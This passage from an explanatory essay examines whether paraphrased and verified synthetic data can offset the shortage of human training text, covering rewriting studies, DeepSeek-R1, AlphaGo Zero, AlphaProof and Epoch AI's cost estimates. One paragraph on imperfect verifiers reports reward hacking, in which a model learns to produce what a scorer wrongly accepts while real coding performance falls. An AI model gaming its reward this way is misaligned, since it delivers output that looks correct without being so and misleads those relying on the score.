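The 32% mixture was the best of the four on general text, and its loss was within 1.1% of the forecast. Roberts and colleagues treat this as evidence against the projection that paraphrasing stops helping above 7 billion parameters. The two results can be reconciled because the models were tested on different kinds of text. Qin and colleagues used held-out text from the corpus they trained on, and for that test it is hard to find better training data than fresh text from the same corpus. Roberts and colleagues used many sources that FineWeb-Edu covers poorly.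 Their formula implies that if the test text and the human training text were alike, the lowest floor would be at R = 0.

The gains are also very uneven. Programming languages, one of the 16 sources, account for a third of the average improvement. Results improved slightly on Wikipedia text and got slightly worse on one large web source, while question-answering accuracy hardly changed. The rewrites probably passed on some of what SmolLM2 had learned from its better maths and code data.

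The fitted floor is further evidence of this. A rewrite fraction of 33% lowers it by 0.083 bits per byte, but by the formula a fraction of 10% achieves about 92% of that reduction. The first few percent wouldn't matter so much if rewrites were simply good substitutes for human text, so it's more likely that they supply something the corpus lacked and that a little of it is enough. When Roberts and colleagues switched to DCLM, a better web corpus, the best fraction they tested was 10%, and the fitted gain was only 0.006 bits per byte.

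The 32% model beat its generator on 10 of the 16 sources with about a tenth of the generator's training compute, but the rewrites contributed only modestly to that result. The model trained only on human text already beat the generator on six of those 10, and on the other four the 32% model's lead was less than 0.01 bits per byte.

### Results when human text runs out

The second setting is closer to the problem the largest developers will face. Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion human tokens and trained target models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. Each target had its own generator of the same size, trained for one pass over those tokens. They set compute budgets of 3 to 24 passes over the human text and tried six rewrite fractions at each budget.

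For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best tested fraction of rewrites in the training data rose from 0.13 at the smallest budget to 0.71 at the largest. At the largest budget, the model trained on about 58 billion tokens of rewrites and made nearly five passes over the human text. Rewriting added 47% to the training compute, but the alternative was to repeat the human text 24 times.

The 3-billion-parameter model trained only on repeated human text finished much worse than the best mixture, at 1.512 bits per byte compared with about 1.165. A fairer comparison uses the human-only run's best checkpoint, which scored 1.241 before repetition caused most of the damage. Rewrites alone scored 1.264, so the human text was still useful after several passes. The best mixture beat the best human-only run at every model size.

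A better training recipe for repeated data might narrow the gap. Kim and colleagues estimate that their heavier weight decay makes training on a small corpus 2.29 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe does. Roberts and colleagues tuned their training settings on one small model with 2.5 billion tokens and did not tune them for heavy repetition.

The benefit again varied by subject. Rewrites helped the 3-billion-parameter model with maths and code at every budget, but they helped with question answering only at budgets above six passes. The 550-million-parameter model did best on question answering without rewrites, except at one budget.

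### Is rewriting only distillation?

When human text is plentiful, the gains from rewriting, especially on code, could come mostly from distillation from a stronger model. If so, rewriting would be of little use in that setting to the developer of the strongest model.

Studies of generator size give some reason for doubt. Roberts and colleagues report that a 1.8-billion-parameter generator kept most of the gain from a 7-billion one in work by Maini, Seto and colleagues, and that a 2025 follow-up found little benefit beyond 3 billion. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a 70-billion-parameter generator did no better than an 8-billion one, and did worse on encyclopedic rewrites. But these comparisons don't settle the question, because even a small generator may have trained on trillions of tokens that the target model never saw.

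The same-size generators are a much better test. Their only outside data was 7 million tokens of sample rewrites by a stronger model, GLM-5.2, used to teach them the four formats. That is about 0.14% of the human corpus, too little to convey much general knowledge, yet the generators' own rewrites still helped. The targets also surpassed these generators, but that is weaker evidence because each target had at least three times the compute.

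Roberts and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on the pretraining corpus itself instead of using an outside one, and that a 3-billion-parameter model still gained from the generated documents. Yang and colleagues' method is broader than rewriting, however, because it learns how documents relate to one another and generates new ones from those relations.

A better generator sometimes helps, even with the same human data. When a 1-billion-parameter target model trained only on rewrites, using a 3-billion-parameter generator closed about half the gap to a 3-billion-parameter target. In the best mixtures of human text and rewrites, it closed at most 22% of that gap. So distillation probably accounts for a good part of the largest gains, but it doesn't explain all of the benefit of rewriting.

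### Getting more from each document

Simple paraphrases of one document soon become repetitive. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, tried to avoid this by extracting concepts from mathematical web pages and combining them, sometimes from several pages, into new problems. When they started from 2,000 documents, an 8-billion-parameter model kept improving as they increased the number of problems per document to 150, whereas rephrasing existing problems stopped helping much earlier.

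They also project that gains level off at around 300 billion synthetic tokens, more than 60 times the size of the largest dataset they trained on, which had 4.5 billion. On the same curves, a 3-billion-parameter model overtakes an 8-billion one at a trillion tokens, which is hard to believe and a good reason not to rely on the exact 300 billion figure. They fine-tuned existing models on answers from a 72-billion-parameter maths model, so the work also involves a lot of distillation.

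In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) train the generator, the model that rewrites human text, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. They reward rewrites that are well written, faithful to the source and useful to the target model at its current stage of training. To estimate usefulness, they train the target briefly on a reference set of varied language tasks and measure how much its loss on the rewrite falls. A large fall suggests that the rewrite contains something similar to the reference set that the target hasn't yet learned. Whenever the target stops improving, they update the generator and rewrite the human text again.

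They tested this on models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters, each with a tenth of the human text it would have under the standard ratio. The method yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repeating the human text. Effective tokens are the amount of fresh text that would give the same benchmark accuracy. At the two larger sizes, the method beat training on an equal amount of fresh text. The human text came from DCLM, a corpus that Roberts and colleagues found almost useless to rewrite when fresh text was plentiful, so the scarcity of human text seems to matter more than its quality.

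The experiment still relied on outside help, because both generators started from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, which was trained on far more data than the target models, and a judge trained on labels from Google's Gemini checked the faithfulness of some of the rewrites. The usefulness reward also gives higher scores to text that resembles the reference tasks, which may help more on benchmarks than in general use. Each new set of rewrites starts from the human documents, so the experiment doesn't test whether errors would compound if later generators were trained on earlier rewrites.

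Even if the same multiple held for the largest models, it would cover only about two years of growth in developers' demand for text.

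## The case that compute can produce new training data

Rewriting depends on documents that people have already written. A model could get past that limit by producing text that is both new and correct. The main reason to think this is possible is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm them. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a developer can generate several hundred attempts, keep those that pass the check, and train on answers far better than the model usually gives.

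Epoch AI argued in 2024 that compute can produce new training data. Its clearest example was code, which a developer can check by running tests, but it suggested that the argument might apply much more widely, since reviewing a research paper is easier than writing one.

### One step of the loop

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it with reinforcement learning on questions in maths, coding, science and logic. It called the result R1-Zero.

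At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A simple program then compared the final answers with reference answers or ran the code against tests, and gave each attempt a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. (A separate reward encouraged the required format.) The training algorithm scored each attempt against the others on the same question:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

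Here r is the attempt's own reward. The update makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four of the 16 attempts are right, A is 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one is right, its A is 3.87, so rare successes have more influence. If all 16 fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

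Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also became longer, and it rechecked its work more often, although this training included no human-written examples of reasoning. To check whether the base model had picked up these habits from other reasoning models' output on the web, DeepSeek repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning model. The retrained model scored 22.3% on the same competition, compared with 7.9% for the version of Qwen2-Math-7B trained in the usual way to follow instructions.

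The verifier supplied very little information in the sense of the data processing inequality. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, so the verdicts on all 5.3 million attempts total less than 0.7 megabytes. Most of the improvement probably came from computation, as the model got better at using what it had already learned.

### The human input that remains

AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, needed the least human input, using no human games and no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that it began by playing at random against itself. It chose moves by combining a neural network with a search algorithm, then trained the network to predict those moves and the eventual winner, so it played better in the next games. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion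 Lee Sedol.

But the rules of Go are also a perfect verifier, because they determine who won every finished game. Even a game between two random players has a winner, so the program had something to learn from at the start.

Mathematics has a comparable verifier in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. However, random strings of symbols almost never form a valid proof, so a system can't easily learn from scratch. Google DeepMind (2024) built AlphaProof by combining a pretrained language model with the learning algorithm from AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor.

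AlphaProof also needed problems to practise on. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, and how AlphaProof learned by trying to prove them. Translation errors matter less than they might seem to, because a mistranslated problem can still be good practice and Lean will still check the proof correctly.

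*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that for especially hard problems, AlphaProof ran a separate round of reinforcement learning on each problem and variants of it. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest. Together with a geometry system, it scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof started from problems written by people and a language model that had already been pretrained. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that AlphaProof had trained purely on self-generated data, which may be a fair description of the proofs alone.

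R1-Zero likewise relied on a pretrained model and on questions that mostly came from people. Even some of DeepSeek's verifiers needed human input. For several thousand programming problems without public tests, DeepSeek had a model write candidate tests, then used existing correct and incorrect solutions to select the reliable ones.

Epoch AI's 2025 report cites an estimate that R1's reinforcement learning used tens of millions of human-generated tokens and led to trillions of generated ones. The human figure is plausible, since the maths, science and logic questions come to about 13 million tokens without the code. The generated figure looks too high. Even if every R1-Zero attempt had reached the maximum length DeepSeek allowed, they would total only about 0.2 trillion tokens, and the later training of R1 itself took less than half as much computing time. There could still be several thousand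 generated tokens for each human one.

### Passing the results to smaller models

DeepSeek also turned the loop's output into an ordinary dataset. It generated several answers to each prompt with a partly trained version of R1 and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It then added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, some reused from an earlier model's training data. The full set of roughly 800,000 examples contains about 4.3 billion tokens.

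The company fine-tuned six smaller models on this dataset without any reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
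|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model trained by reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B model distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, by as much as 26 percentage points. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model. Creating the dataset took only about 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero, R1 and the dataset combined.

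This is strong evidence that verified data is useful, but the distilled 32-billion-parameter model still did worse than R1 on all four tests. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The essay *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* suggests that reinforcement learning may be the most efficient way to reach a new ability, which distillation then spreads cheaply. The developer of the strongest model still has to pay for the reinforcement learning.

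### What it would cost at the frontier

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much compute such a developer would need to train its next model on generated data. The estimate assumes a generator with N parameters and a target model trained with ten times as much compute as the generator. Because the best model size grows with the square root of compute, the target has √10 × N parameters, and training it takes 6√10 × N FLOP per token, or about 19N.

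Generating a token normally takes about 2N FLOP. But ordinary output from the generator would be too poor for the stronger target, so Epoch AI has the generator reason step by step, at ten times the usual cost. Its earlier research had found that this improves a model's output about as much as training with ten times the compute. The cost of generating each token, relative to training on it, is then

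(10 × 2N) / (6√10 × N) = √10/3 ≈ 1.05

Generating the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, which doubles the total. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so a doubling is roughly six months of growth, which seems a modest increase for escaping the data limit.

Without the tenfold increase in inference, the overhead would be only about 10%, in the same range as rewriting, but the formula doesn't show whether the resulting data would be good enough. The estimate is only right if ten times the inference gives the same quality as ten times the training. If the same improvement took a hundred times the inference, generation would use more than ten times as much compute as training. Rejected attempts use compute too, so keeping only one answer in ten would multiply the compute used for generation by ten again.

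Epoch AI reports that DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to generate games for AlphaGo Zero as to train the network. But Epoch AI called its own estimate very speculative, because nobody had yet applied the method successfully at scale to pretraining a frontier model. It also warned of model collapse and noted that the gains from extra inference usually level off after one or two orders of magnitude, though they may continue for longer in tasks such as coding with unlimited attempts. One generator might therefore support one or two tenfold increases in training compute. The developer would then have to train a better generator, with no guarantee that extra inference would help it as much.

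Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its 2024 projections because the evidence was mixed. It was more confident by September 2025, when it published a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. Its forecast that data as a whole would last beyond 2030 assumed that either synthetic data or images, audio and video would make up for the shortage of human text. Epoch AI also thought developers might move compute towards reasoning training, which needs relatively little human data. This shift would reduce the demand for human text but would not produce a substitute for it in pretraining.

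### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 95% of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right 1% of the time, only 17% are, because wrong attempts are much more common. Generating more attempts doesn't change these percentages. The accepted answers are therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where new data would be most valuable. This helps to explain why extra inference stops helping.

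Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse by teaching the model to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts, which researchers call reward hacking. When DeepSeek used another model to score answers for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used these preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, and avoided learned reward models when training R1-Zero. It also left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because they were hard to check, but Lean can check any proof that a model can write formally.

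An imperfect verifier can still be useful. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) studied computing the eigenvalues of matrices and summarising news articles, two tasks on which training on unfiltered generated data made models worse. Selecting the data with a verifier prevented the deterioration, even when the verifier was imperfect. But preventing deterioration is easier than sustaining improvement, and the linear-regression result described earlier shows how a model can eventually inherit its verifier's errors.

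### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

A model can learn from its correct answers only if it produces some. If it solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of including a correct answer. At 0.01%, the chance falls to 0.16%, and nearly all the compute spent on the problem is wasted.

Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that reinforcement learning mainly improves abilities the base model already has. The trained models they tested did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts per problem. Epoch AI cites the paper as early evidence that generated data may be limited to what a model has already learned.

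DeepSeek's failures partly fit this view. Its early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, but the same kind of training worked on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in maths. What the base model had already learned seems to have mattered at least as much as its size.

Given unlimited attempts, a base model can "already do" almost anything. A program that plays Go at random will very occasionally play a brilliant game, but it would be strange to say that AlphaGo Zero merely sharpened an ability the random player had. Each round of training makes some rare successes common, which brings harder problems within reach. A comparison after one training run can't settle the important question of whether this process continues or stalls.

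Longer training appears to help. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) trained a small model for longer and on more varied problems, and reports that the trained model solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt.

The limits measured in 2025 are also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. By November 2026, models had produced machine-checked proofs of long-open problems, so they were not confined to results people had already written down. It is less clear how much of this ability came from reinforcement learning rather than from pretraining or long searches on the problems themselves. Either way, each proof is a correct new text that a developer can use to train the next model.

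### Subjects without a cheap check

Most human writing is about things no program can check. A developer can test a generated sorting program in milliseconds, but a claim about a drug may need a clinical trial, and no test can show whether an essay is good.

One response is to use a model as the judge. DeepSeek found that this worked well for short answers when the judge had a reference answer, but less well for long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective. Epoch AI was more optimistic in 2024, writing that language models had shown they could evaluate work comparably to human verifiers. But even a good judge can't replace missing measurements. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* makes a similar point about experimental science, where published papers leave out most of the failed attempts and discussion that a model would need to learn from. It suggests that detailed experiment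 logs and simulations could fill part of the gap.

The other hope is that practice on maths and code transfers to everything else. R1 improved on its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, well beyond those subjects. On AlpacaEval, which uses a model to judge open-ended answers, R1 scored 87.6% and V3 scored 70.0%. But R1's training also included about 200,000 non-reasoning examples and rewards for helpfulness, and *DeepSeek-R1* links the improvement in following instructions to data of this kind. On short factual questions, R1 was more accurate than V3 in English (30.1% against 24.9%) but less accurate in Chinese (63.7% against 68.0%), so practice on checkable problems did not reliably improve factual accuracy.

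R1-Zero is a cleaner test of transfer because it trained only on questions with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's performance was limited in writing and open-domain question answering. The model did well on graduate-level science questions, but this isn't much evidence of transfer because its training had included 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and related subjects.

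The essay makes the stronger claim that there are "no notable signs of generalization" beyond the tasks that models train on. R1-Zero is not enough to support that conclusion, because its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which would have hurt its writing whatever it had learned. A better experiment would give two copies of a model the same general training, add verified maths and code to only one, and compare them on history, law and ordinary prose.
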